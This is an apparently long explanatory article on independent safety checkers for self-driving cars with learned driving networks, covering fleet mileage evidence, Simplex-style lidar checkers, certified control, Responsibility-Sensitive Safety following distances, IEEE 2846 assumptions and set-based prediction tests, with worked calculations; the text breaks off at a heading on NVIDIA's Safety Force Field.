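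If 500,000 privately owned cars each drove 30 miles a day with the software on, they would cover 300 million miles in 20 days. But these cars have drivers who can correct the network's mistakes, so the record measures the driver and the software together. The record is also hard to interpret. Tesla says its supervised system has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, while the newsletter article *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) uses federal crash reports to argue that crashes are rising faster than mileage. City streets made up 42% of the miles in Tesla's October report, up from 36% a year earlier. If city driving has three times the crash rate of motorway driving, that shift alone would raise the average rate by about 7%.

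Miles driven before a major software change may not show that the new version is safe. They are still relevant if the new version drives much like the old one, but a retrained network can lose an ability that nobody thought to test. Kendall says that Wayve updates its large models every month. To repeat the 300-million-mile test for a new version within a month, a company would need over 16,000 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour. A checker with an independent proof avoids much of this problem, since the proof still holds after the learned system is updated.

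Simulation can cover far more miles than any fleet. Waabi uses road testing mainly for final validation, and says the value of this approach depends on how accurately its simulator represents reality. Kendall calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, since anyone with a perfect simulator would already have solved self-driving. Waabi also proposes limiting each deployment, for example by capping its miles. At a rate of 1 fatality per 100 million miles, a deployment of 1 million miles has about a 1% chance of a fatality. The cap keeps the total risk small while evidence accumulates, but doesn't reduce the risk per mile.

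### The dispute of August 2026

In the ten lessons it published on 26 August 2026, Waymo called its validation layer non-negotiable for driverless operation at scale. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that Waymo had found pure end-to-end systems not safe enough for a service of its size. He argued that even the best models hallucinate, and that a car can't reload an answer the way a chatbot user can.

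Waymo has far more driverless experience than its rivals, so its judgement deserves weight. But it also has a commercial interest, since, as Axios points out, the safety standards it wants regulators to adopt would favour the company with the longest record. Waymo's finding also concerns its own attempts at end-to-end driving, which may have failed for reasons that don't apply to another company's network.

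The two sides partly agree. Waymo also prefers a few large models to many specialised ones, and wants data, rather than "brittle human priors", to determine what matters in a scene. It defines "pure" end-to-end as a network that takes in raw pixels and directly outputs steering commands. Waabi's system checks commands, so it may not fit that definition. The two sides still disagree about whether a separate component must be able to block what the network proposes.

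Waymo also argues that neither simulation nor supervised driving can replace experience with no human in the car. It calls the gradual improvement of driver assistance into full autonomy a "false summit", which Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reads as a criticism of Tesla.

Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi but quotes no reply from them. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, attacked Waymo in October on grounds unrelated to whether a network needs a checker. He called its cars "pet destroyers" (Price, 2026, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars 'pet destroyers'*) and declared victory after Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week. Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles as Tesla nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

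In their general statements, the companies answer the "black box" charge differently. Waabi's *Redefining safety* describes the company's end-to-end system as "fully interpretable", so that engineers can see exactly why it made a decision. Kendall, speaking about a year before the dispute, said that good tools now exist for understanding these networks, but called it naive to expect to trace a complex machine's behaviour to a single cause. Explaining a decision helps engineers correct the network later, but it doesn't stop a bad trajectory during the drive unless something acts on the explanation in time.

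### openpilot's firmware limits

A design can also limit the network's commands without checking them against the surrounding traffic. comma.ai does this in openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that owners can add to many cars. A neural network plans the driving, but its commands reach the car through a small program on a separate microcontroller. comma.ai's safety documentation requires that the driver always be able to retake control immediately, for example by pressing the brake pedal, and that the car not change its path too quickly for the driver to react.

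The firmware enforces these requirements by monitoring the pedals and buttons and blocking commands that are too strong or change too fast. Typical limits are 2 metres per second squared for acceleration and 3.5 for braking. These checks need no cameras or predictions about other road users, so the code can be short and engineers can test it thoroughly.

But the firmware would not stop the car from hitting a stationary lorry. If the network fails to detect the lorry and holds the speed at 20 metres per second, the requested acceleration is zero, which is well within the limits. The firmware passes the command on until the driver intervenes. The firmware also limits braking, so the network alone would need 57 metres to stop from that speed, compared with 40 metres at the 5 metres per second squared assumed in the earlier lorry example.

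Even the limits on steering depend on an attentive driver. According to comma.ai's documentation, maximum steering would move the car 1 metre sideways in 0.9 seconds. At the same sideways acceleration, it would move about 2.8 metres, most of a lane's width, in the 1.5 seconds people need to react to a surprise. A driver with hands on the wheel may feel the pull and respond sooner. Waabi's limits on commands appear to serve a similar purpose, but its lorries are meant to drive with nobody on board, so those limits can't depend on a human to notice what the network has missed.

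## Can the checker see what the driving function missed?

Openpilot's firmware can't stop a car from hitting a stationary lorry. To do that, a checker needs the lorry's position. Classical Simplex assumes the system's state is known, but a car has to get that state from perception software, which may have missed the lorry.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four fatal crashes of cars under automated control for which investigators had published reports. In three, the system failed to detect a lorry, a trailer or a crash cushion in the car's path. In the fourth, it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person. Missed obstacles may not have been the only cause of these crashes, but they are the kind of error a checker should catch.

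### When both miss the same obstacle

Suppose the driving function misses 1 critical obstacle in 10,000 and the checker misses 1 in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle 1 time in 10 million. Now suppose instead that the checker also misses 5% of the obstacles the driving function misses, perhaps because both have trouble in fog. Both then miss the same obstacle 5 times in a million (0.0001 × 0.05), which is 50 times as often. The pair still misses only one-twentieth as many obstacles as the driving function alone. However, making the checker better at detecting other obstacles would barely help, because the shared 5% would remain.

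Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why such overlap is normal even when separate teams build the two systems. Some situations are harder than others for any design, so if one system fails, the situation was probably a hard one and the other system is more likely to fail too. For example, a pedestrian in dark clothes, half hidden behind a parked van at night, is difficult for almost any detector.

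They also describe a case in which multiplying two probabilities is legitimate. Suppose one of the two systems is so simple that it may contain no faults at all. The probability that both fail is then at most

p_A × p_B

where p_A is the probability that the complex system fails in a given situation, and p_B is the probability that the simple one contains any fault that could ever make it fail. This works because the simple system either has such a fault or doesn't, whatever situation comes up. At worst, a faulty simple system fails every time the complex one does. If p_A is 1 in 10,000 and engineers see a 1% chance that the simple system is faulty, the bound is 1 in a million.

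Littlewood and Rushby developed this argument for systems like the one that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, which pairs about 100,000 lines of software with a simple hard-wired backup. The argument is harder to apply to a car, because a detector that fails in fog is not faultless in this sense, however well its code works. The bound could therefore cover only conditions in which detection is certain.

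Otherwise, engineers have to measure the overlap. They can collect obstacles that the driving function missed and replay the sensor data through the checker. If the checker detects all of a random sample of 60, then by the rule of three they can be 95% confident that it misses less than 5% of the obstacles the driving function misses. To support the figure of 1 in 10 million, they would have to show that this fraction is below 0.1%. That would take 3,000 misses, all detected by the checker, and the driving function would have to encounter about 30 million critical obstacles to produce them.

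Retraining the driving network can make a measurement of the checker's effectiveness out of date. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) trained an end-to-end driving network in simulation and saved it at several stages. They paired each version with a lidar-based monitor that could trigger emergency braking. When a drive ended in a crash, they replayed it with the monitor able to brake during the last two seconds. They found that improving the network could reduce the share of crashes that the monitor prevented.

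Improving the driving function can make the car less safe if the remaining failures are harder for the monitor to catch. Suppose an early version would crash 100 times in a given distance and the monitor prevents 90% of those crashes, leaving 10. A better version would crash only 50 times, but these are harder cases and the monitor prevents 70% of them, leaving 15. Terrosi and colleagues used a primitive simulated car and driving functions with little training, so their study shows that this can happen but not how often it would in a real fleet.

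### Checkers that rely on the network's own perception

The overlap is greatest when the checker gets its list of objects from the driving function. Both then miss any obstacle that isn't on the list, so the pair in the example would miss 1 obstacle in 10,000, the same as the driving function alone.

A checker that relies on the network's own outputs can still catch planning errors, such as a proposed path through a lorry the network has listed. If 8 out of 10 dangerous proposals result from bad planning and 2 from missed obstacles, a perfect checker of this type would stop only the 8. SafetyNet's fallback layer works this way, and so does a guard from KAUST, a Saudi university, which reads the driving policy's own outputs. Checks based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety usually do too. To catch dangerous proposals that result from missed obstacles, a checker has to process sensor data itself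 or require evidence from the sensors.

### A lidar detector with a provable range

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) begins by working out the minimum information a checker needs to avoid a collision, which is the distance to the nearest part of each obstacle and the line across the road that the obstacle blocks. The checker doesn't need to identify the obstacle. Overestimating the distance is dangerous, so that error needs a strict limit, while underestimating it only makes the car more cautious.

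These modest requirements allowed them to use Depth Clustering, an existing algorithm that relies on geometry instead of a neural network. A lidar on the roof sends out beams in vertical columns, and the software separates the road from obstacles as follows:

1. It assumes that the lowest beam in each column hits the road.
2. Moving up the column, it calculates the slope of the line between each point and the next. On a flat road the slope is zero.
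3. When the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, it marks the upper point as part of an obstacle, along with every point above it.

This always works if two neighbouring beams hit the same upright surface. The slope is 0 degrees on the road and 90 degrees between the two points they hit. It changes from 0 to 90 degrees in at most two steps, so at least one step must be 45 degrees or more, well above the threshold.

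Whether two beams hit an obstacle depends on its height and distance. Suppose neighbouring beams are 0.4 degrees apart. At 50 metres, they are about 35 centimetres apart vertically. The lowest beam that clears the road hits an obstacle no more than 35 centimetres up, and the next hits it no more than 70 centimetres up. The software is therefore certain to detect any upright obstacle at least 70 centimetres tall. At 25 metres, 35 centimetres is enough. In general, detection is certain when

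y ≥ kx + b

where y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. In this simplified example, k is about 0.014 and b is zero. Bansal and colleagues extend the analysis to sloping surfaces, hills, measurement noise and obstacles that don't touch the ground, such as the body of a car between its wheels. The same team's approach also appears in *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023), which adapts the two-beam rule to air taxis.

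The guarantee has several conditions. Every beam that hits a solid object within range must return a signal, which may not happen in fog or with a very absorbent surface. The obstacle must be wide enough for the beams to hit it, which means about 17 centimetres at 75 metres for the lidar in the study. At least one beam must also hit the road in front of the obstacle, so the guarantee excludes obstacles within 6.7 metres of that roof-mounted lidar unless lower sensors cover the area.

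The proof covers only the separation of obstacles from the road. The full algorithm then filters out noise and groups the remaining points, which reduces false alarms. If the filter discarded a real obstacle, the car could hit it even if every proven step worked correctly.

The team also tested the detector on real recordings, using 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset. These scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison accepted 7,402 detections and flagged 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to one vehicle that the software had split into pieces, so they counted none as misses.

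The same vehicle can appear in many consecutive frames, so the 7,565 cases amount to far fewer separate tests. The result therefore doesn't establish a miss rate below about 1 in 2,500, as it would if the cases were independent. The recordings support the geometry in good weather, but they can't show how the detector performs in fog or heavy rain.

### From detection range to a speed limit

Perception Simplex uses this detector as a checker. Suppose a regulation requires cars to avoid every obstacle of at least a certain height. The formula for y gives the greatest distance at which the detector is certain to find one, and the car must be able to stop within that distance. If the lidar's range is shorter, the car must stop within that instead. For a stopping distance D, braking a and delay L, the highest safe speed is

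v_max = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

The car's speed limit is the speed v at which the distance covered during the delay L, vL, plus the braking distance at deceleration a, v²/2a, equals the detector's guaranteed range D. With braking of 6 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the limit with the simplified detector is 23.3 metres per second (84 km/h) if the car only has to avoid obstacles 70 centimetres tall. For obstacles half that height, it falls to 16.2 metres per second (58 km/h). The car must obey the limit even when the road is clear, because the next low obstacle may come into view only at the edge of the guaranteed range.

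Whenever new detections arrive, the checker goes through the obstacles found by the lidar algorithm. It ignores obstacles that the driving function has also detected and those that could not collide with the car in the time the car needs to stop. If any obstacle remains, the checker brakes.

Bansal and colleagues tested the design in simulation with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They used a 32-beam lidar and required it to detect the 0.75-metre-high back of a saloon car. This gave a speed limit of 17.71 metres per second (64 km/h). The lidar had a range of 100 metres, but this speed limit corresponds to guaranteed detection at only about 21 metres.

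The team ran 2,400 simulations, with starting speeds from 5 to 40 metres per second and an obstacle 10 to 100 metres ahead. In a third of them, they removed the obstacle from the driving function's output. Below the speed limit, these runs had the same outcomes as braking immediately. No checker could have prevented some of the collisions. For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 15 metres to stop, so it can't avoid an obstacle 10 metres away. Above the limit, there were more collisions with the checker than with immediate braking, because detection sometimes came too late.

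The calculation assumed a delay of 0.01 seconds, but the team's measured worst-case times for detecting obstacles and handling faults add up to 0.048 seconds. Using that figure would lower the limit only slightly, to about 17.4 metres per second.

Bad weather matters much more. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze reduces the lidar's range tenfold and dense fog a hundredfold. In haze, a range of 10 metres would limit the simulated car to about 12 metres per second. In dense fog, the range would be 1 metre, but the lowest beam meets the road at 3.9 metres, so the guarantee would no longer apply. The car also needs some way to measure visibility and slow down in time, which the researchers leave to other work.

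Perception Simplex protects against obstacles that the driving function fails to detect, but not against bad decisions about obstacles it does detect. Suppose a deer jumps in front of the car. If the driving function misses it, the checker brakes. Once the driving function detects the deer, the checker releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer. The researchers chose this because hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another vehicle, and their checker can't compare the two. So the checker also wouldn't intervene if the driving function detected a lorry and still drove into it.

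### Using some of the network's outputs

Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, so it may brake for a parked car that is close to the lane but not in it. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, let the checker use some learned outputs to avoid such stops. They represent the driving software as a network of modules, with an arrow wherever a fault in one module can spread to another. Whether the checker may use an output depends on how it is connected to the learned obstacle detector:

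- Independent outputs have no path of arrows to or from the obstacle detector. Lane detection is the main example, and the checker may use it.
- Upstream outputs feed into the obstacle detector. The checker may not use them, because a single fault could then make both miss the same obstacle. For instance, a learned program that removes rain from lidar data might also remove a pedestrian.
- Downstream outputs, such as the planned path, depend on the obstacle detector. The design excludes them because sending them back to the checker would create a loop, which the proof does not cover.

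"Independent" here means only that there is no path between the two outputs, which is narrower than its meaning in the calculation of joint misses. Both outputs can still rely on the same camera, or on the same early layers of an end-to-end network. One fault could then corrupt both the lane lines and the obstacle list. The guarantee would not apply, because it covers faults in obstacle detection only when lane detection is correct.

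A lane error could put an obstacle from the car's own lane in the next one. The checker would then ease off the accelerator instead of braking. To measure the added risk, suppose that both learned modules are faulty. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault leads to a failure by itself, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle would do so without a checker, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the checker. Perception Simplex then fails with probability f₁, and Synergistic Simplex with probability

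f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

With f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, the probability of failure rises from 10% to about 50%. Bansal and colleagues describe the increase as marginal, which would be true only if lane faults rarely misled the checker or rarely coincided with missed obstacles. They also argue that a car needs correct lane detection to drive safely anyway, just as it needs working brakes. This argument is reasonable for a lasting failure, but a brief lane error might do no harm unless the checker depended on the lane lines at that moment.

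The design was tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, with an end-to-end policy called TransFuser++. To simulate a missed obstacle, the policy's commands were recorded on an empty road and replayed with an obstacle present. Each system drove 10 times in each condition.

| System | Obstacle in the lane: crashes | Obstacle in the lane: routes completed | Obstacle near the lane: crashes | Obstacle near the lane: routes completed |
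|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned agent alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex with lane information | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With an undetected obstacle in the lane, the learned agent always crashed, while both checkers always stopped the car. With an obstacle near the lane, lane information raised route completion from 10% to 70%. If lane information made no difference, an improvement at least this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The evidence that the checkers prevent crashes is weaker, because a system that crashed in a quarter of such situations would still have about a 6% chance of avoiding a crash in 10 runs. The proof is a stronger reason to expect the checker to stop for an obstacle in the lane.

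In Synergistic Simplex, the checker can also send information to the driving function. It sends the location of the missed obstacle and requests a new plan instead of braking immediately. It accepts the new plan if it is safe and brakes if it isn't. TransFuser++ could not take such requests, so the team tested this part separately with a planner in nuPlan, another simulator. The car completed 29 of 39 routes with an undetected obstacle in its lane, and succeeded only when the planner began to change lanes early enough. The researchers have not yet tested both directions of communication in one driving system.

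All of these results assume that obstacles are stationary, sensors work and lane detection is correct. The guarantee also holds for obstacles moving away from the car, which makes it more useful on motorways, but it does not cover a pedestrian stepping into the road. Assuming that the sensors work also excludes faults that could affect both the driving function and the checker. TransFuser++ uses cameras and lidar, and the checker uses lidar, so if they share a lidar, dirt on it could impair both.

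### How certified control's checks performed

In Perception Simplex, a black object that absorbs the lidar beams may produce no points, so the checker finds no obstacle. Certified control requires the driving function to submit sensor readings as evidence that its path is clear, so the same object leaves a hole in the evidence and the monitor rejects the proposed path. The disadvantage is that an open road can also leave a hole, because the upper beams may have nothing to reflect from.

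The lidar monitor passed its tests with confetti and plastic cables, but the tests used a model car, and the monitor assumed it was always travelling at top speed. The researchers had not yet added the cryptographic signatures for the lidar points. In separate timing tests, Jackson and colleagues found that a simple method could sign and verify 100 points in 1.4 milliseconds, so this step should not slow the monitor much. Thin horizontal obstacles are a more serious problem because the lidar scans at fixed heights, and the driving function can't fill the gaps between those heights by submitting more points.

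The team applied the camera checks to recorded drives with openpilot, including roads other than motorways and a rainy night. The monitor detected several incorrect lane estimates, all of which openpilot corrected by itself within a few seconds. But it also rejected evidence when a queue of cars at traffic lights hid the lane lines. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, longer than a 0.1-second control cycle.

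A lane estimate can also match the camera image and still be wrong. The team laid one strip of tape on the floor and another on a raised platform, so that they looked like a normal pair of lane lines from the camera's position. When the driving function had to submit lidar points for both lines, the monitor found that one was above the ground and rejected it. However, the program that located the ground worked poorly on steep or uneven roads.

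Jackson and colleagues describe individual successes and failures in these tests but don't report how often each occurred, so their results can't be used to calculate the checker's miss rate or the fraction of misses it shares with the driving function.

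## What must the checker assume about other road users?

The guarantee in Perception Simplex covers obstacles that stand still or move away from the car. Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians can also brake, swerve or step into the road, so a checker must make assumptions about what they will do in the next few seconds.

No assumption can rule out every collision. A car waiting at a red light can't avoid a lorry that drives into the back of it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* gives the example of a car on a motorway with others ahead, behind and on both sides. If any of them steered into the car, it would have nowhere to go. The car can't avoid being surrounded like this on any busy road with more than two lanes.

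A checker can't usefully assume that all other road users will behave as badly as possible. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022), a survey, points out that if every driver in dense traffic wanted to hit the automated car, it would probably have a collision every few seconds. But a checker that assumed everyone obeyed every rule would approve manoeuvres that fail as soon as somebody drives a little too fast.

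Designers therefore promise only that the automated car won't cause a crash. They specify what other road users may reasonably do and prove that the car avoids a collision as long as everyone stays within those limits. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) supports this aim on the grounds that no single driver can ensure absolute safety in public traffic.

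### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known method of this kind. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua designed it as a mathematical version of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. It has five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

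The rule about hitting someone from behind leads to a minimum following distance. Suppose the car ahead, travelling at speed v_f, suddenly brakes as hard as the designer thinks possible, b_front. The automated car behind is travelling at v_r. Its stopping distance follows from much the same sum as for a stationary obstacle: at worst it accelerates at a rate a during its response time ρ, then brakes at b_own or harder. Meanwhile, the car ahead covers v_f²/2b_front before it stops, and the gap has to make up the difference:

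d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b_own − v_f²/2b_front

If the result is negative, d_min is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The automated car responds in 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during that time, and then brakes at 4. It covers 12.75 metres before braking and 26²/8 = 84.5 metres while braking, a total of 97.25 metres. If the car ahead can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it covers 25²/16 = 39 metres, and the gap must be 58 metres. If it can only brake at 6, it covers 52 metres, and a gap of 45 metres is enough.

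| Hardest braking assumed for the car ahead | Minimum gap at 25 m/s | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 45 m | 1.8 |
| 8 m/s² | 58 m | 2.3 |
| 10 m/s² | 66 m | 2.6 |
| No limit (the car ahead stops instantly) | 97 m | 3.9 |

The guarantee therefore depends on how hard the checker assumes the car ahead can brake, and someone has to choose that value. If the checker assumes 6 metres per second squared and the car ahead brakes at 8, the 45-metre gap is 13 metres too short. In the worst case, the automated car follows the formula exactly and still hits the car ahead at about 10 metres per second (37 km/h).

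The automated car can't measure the brakes of the car in front, so it can't work out for itself what maximum braking to assume. A high value makes the proof apply to more real situations but leads to very defensive driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that setting such values is a job for regulators, because the values determine what any driver, human or robotic, may assume about others.

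The automated car's own braking matters just as much. If the car can reliably brake at 6 metres per second squared or more, instead of 4, the 58-metre gap shrinks to 30 metres. Designers can measure this value on a test track, although it changes with the road surface.

### Proper response and the inductive proof

In RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is shorter than d_min. The car behind must then make a "proper response". During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that, it must brake at b_own or harder until the gap is safe or it has stopped. Once stopped, it must not set off while the situation is still dangerous. The car ahead must not brake harder than b_front.

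The proof that the car behind never hits the one ahead uses the same kind of induction as the lorry example. The car behind sets off only when the gap is safe. If the gap later becomes unsafe, it was exactly d_min a moment earlier, which is enough for the proper response to prevent a collision. The response ends either with a safe gap or with the car at rest, and the same argument then applies again.

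The states with a safe gap thus form a recoverable set for two moving cars, and a checker does not need to override the learned driving function while the car stays in that set. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses an RSS-style stopping distance in this way to limit throttle and brake.

When many road users are nearby, the car calculates its response to each one separately and obeys the strictest limit. This works only because no two responses can conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car in front at the same time.

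*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked proof that the RSS rules for driving in a line are safe and optimal. The proof was done in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion. The project also turned the verified model into Python code so that researchers could compare it with a driving simulation.

Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, used the same theorem prover on a safety controller that limits an unverified driving function. Their controller receives a critical position and speed, and the proof shows that the car never exceeds that speed at or beyond that position. A separate component calculates the two values, and the argument's assumptions about other people are part of that calculation. For example, if a pedestrian might step out, the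 component has to choose the critical position accordingly.

### Cars alongside, junctions and hidden road users

RSS also sets a minimum sideways distance. It assumes that two neighbouring cars both drift towards each other during the response time and then correct. If they start with no sideways speed, accelerate sideways at up to 1 metre per second squared for 0.5 seconds and then slow at the same rate, each moves up to 0.25 metres. They therefore need half a metre between them, plus a small allowance for the normal wobble of a car in its lane.

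Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways, and the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If the cars were already in the same lane and the gap between them shrank, the car behind must brake. If they were alongside each other and one moved over, the drivers must stop moving towards each other, and whoever keeps drifting is responsible for a crash.

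At junctions, a car with priority may assume that others will give way, as long as they can still stop in time. It can't insist on its priority, though. If another car is stuck in the junction when the light turns green, the car with the green light has to wait.

Hidden road users are harder to deal with. Suppose a car needs 3 seconds to cross a main road, and a building hides everything more than 60 metres away. If the checker assumes a hidden car could be travelling at any speed, it can never treat the crossing as safe. If it assumes at most 15 metres per second, a hidden car needs at least 4 seconds to arrive, and the crossing is safe on that assumption. But a driver doing 25 metres per second would arrive in 2.4 seconds, before the car had finished crossing.

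RSS lets a driver assume a limit on the speed of hidden road users, including pedestrians behind parked cars. It also lets a driver assume that the vehicle in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever it hides. Without that second assumption, every driver would have to leave enough room to stop for a stationary car just beyond the one ahead.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method's logic, explains that each rule must guarantee that a car obeying it behaves responsibly. The proof that the rule prevents collisions assumes that other road users behave responsibly too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if everybody followed the rules, there would be no collisions, even with hidden road users. On real roads, the theorem only covers encounters in which the others comply. It also assumes correct perception, which Mobileye tries to ensure with its redundant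 channels.

### IEEE 2846 lists the assumptions but not their values

IEEE published a standard on assumptions about other road users, IEEE 2846-2022, in April 2022. In slides from that January, IEEE (2022) explains that drivers judge from experience what is "reasonably foreseeable", which it defines as technically possible and occurring at a credible or measurable rate. Most people don't expect the car ahead to brake at the physical limit, or a pedestrian on the pavement to leap sideways into the road.

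For each of a set of common scenarios, the standard lists quantities that a safety model has to put a limit on:

- For a car following another road user, the model needs a maximum for how hard that road user can brake.
- For a car with somebody behind it, the model needs that driver's maximum acceleration, minimum braking and maximum response time.
- For a pedestrian crossing the road, the limits include a maximum walking speed and a maximum response time.

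The standard gives these limits as symbols and leaves manufacturers to choose the values. If a manufacturer assumes that the car ahead brakes at no more than 6 metres per second squared, its own car will keep a gap of 45 metres. Assuming 8 instead increases the gap to 58 metres, and both choices can comply with the standard.

IEEE quotes a German rule that lets an automated vehicle assume that vehicles in front will brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared, which in the example would mean a gap of 66 metres. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats any braking above 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre. According to the slides, these were the only such assumptions in regulation when the working group finished.

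Choosing values for pedestrians is no easier. The working group's literature review found average speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 metres per second on crossings, a maximum of 4.6 for people crossing elsewhere at junctions, and a maximum running speed of 12.4, about the top speed of a champion sprinter. Suppose a pedestrian stands 4 metres from the car's path. At 2 metres per second they would reach it in 2 seconds, just enough time for a car travelling at 10 metres per second to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a 0.2-second delay. At 4.6 metres per second they would reach it in less than 0.9 seconds, too soon for the car to stop.

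Later work helps with choosing these limits. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (IEEE 3321-2024) covers ways to identify values for a given type of scenario and road. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) gives a method for deriving the limits from real traffic data. Data can show how often people exceed a limit, but somebody still has to decide how often is acceptable. If a manufacturer chose a braking limit that drivers exceed in one hard stop out of 1,000, the proof would not cover that stop.

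The working group's page, IEEE's *WG*, lists an amendment to the standard, 2846a-2025, as pending publication. Neither version covers perception or prediction errors, or guarantees the safety of the overall system. The standard's main use is to make manufacturers state their assumptions so that a regulator can compare them.

### Predicting every legal movement

Software from Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich calculates every place that another road user could legally reach at each moment. This approach is more general than writing a formula for each kind of encounter. The automated car's planned path is safe if it never puts the car in one of those places at the same moment.

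Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, describe the calculation:

1. The software starts from the measured position and speed of a road user, including the possible measurement error.
2. It works out everything that is physically possible. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that can accelerate or brake at 8 metres per second squared in any direction will, after one second, be within 4 metres of a point 15 metres ahead. After two seconds it will be within 16 metres of a point 30 metres ahead.
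3. It removes places the road user could reach only by breaking a rule, such as by leaving the road, exceeding 120% of the speed limit, ignoring another driver's priority or cutting in too close to the automated car.
4. It adds imaginary "phantom" road users wherever a real one might be hidden at the edge of the car's view, and predicts their movements in the same way.

If the designers forget a traffic rule, the predicted area is merely larger than necessary and the car more cautious. If someone breaks a rule, the software stops assuming that this person will follow it. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, the prediction tool's web page, explains that this enlarges the area the person might reach and leaves the automated car less room.

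In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), Pek, Manzinger and colleagues build a checker on the prediction. It can be added to any existing planner, verifies each intended trajectory and keeps a fail-safe trajectory ready. They call the goal "legal safety", which means the car never causes an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the same idea to a large language model that makes driving decisions, and its guarantee also covers only behaviour consistent with the assumed rules.

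### What the Munich group's tests found

*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) reports early test drives with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. Koschi and Althoff give more detailed results. Their group had already compared its predictions with recordings of 1,074 vehicles and 400 pedestrians, and the recorded movements always stayed inside the predicted areas.

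In November 2018 the group let a self-driving BMW follow a fixed path through a car park at 2 metres per second. The planner ignored pedestrians, so only the checker could stop the car. When a pedestrian blocked the way, the checker could not approve a new trajectory, so the car followed the last approved one to a halt. It set off again after the pedestrian walked away.

In March 2019 another BMW made four trips along a 17-kilometre route around Munich. Over 29,818 planning steps, the software made predictions for 163,715 detected road users and 211,863 phantoms. Predicting 2 seconds ahead took about 10 milliseconds per step on average. The researchers had no official approval to let the planner drive, so they calculated the automated car's trajectories afterwards and found a safe one in all but a few situations. In one of these exceptions, the software lacked right-of-way information and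 assumed that an oncoming vehicle might turn across the car's lane.

This shows that the method leaves enough free space to plan in real traffic. Nobody drove those trajectories, so the result doesn't show how other drivers would have reacted to them.

The same trips provide a rare comparison between a checker's assumptions and what people actually do. The software counted how often it had to loosen a limit because a road user had apparently exceeded it:

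| Assumption | How often the software had to loosen it |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles accelerate or brake at no more than 8 m/s² | 0.03% |
| Motor vehicles stay below 120% of the speed limit | 0.21% |
| Pedestrians accelerate at no more than 1 m/s² | 6.91% |
| Pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s | 5.83% |
| Cyclists stay where the map allows them | 31.07% |

According to Koschi and Althoff, most of these apparent violations came from measurement errors or missing map data, such as a cycle path that the map didn't show. One vehicle's measured acceleration exceeded 14 metres per second squared, more than the brakes of ordinary cars can produce. But a checker has to act on its measurements, so a false violation still reduces the car's free space.

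The figures for motor vehicles suggest that 8 metres per second squared is a reasonable limit for ordinary traffic in good conditions. They provide little evidence about emergency braking, which the following distance is meant to allow for, because four trips on one afternoon are unlikely to include many emergencies. The limits for pedestrians look too low, because people often walk faster than 2 metres per second when they hurry, and the group used 2 metres per second squared, twice its default acceleration, in the car park.

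### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

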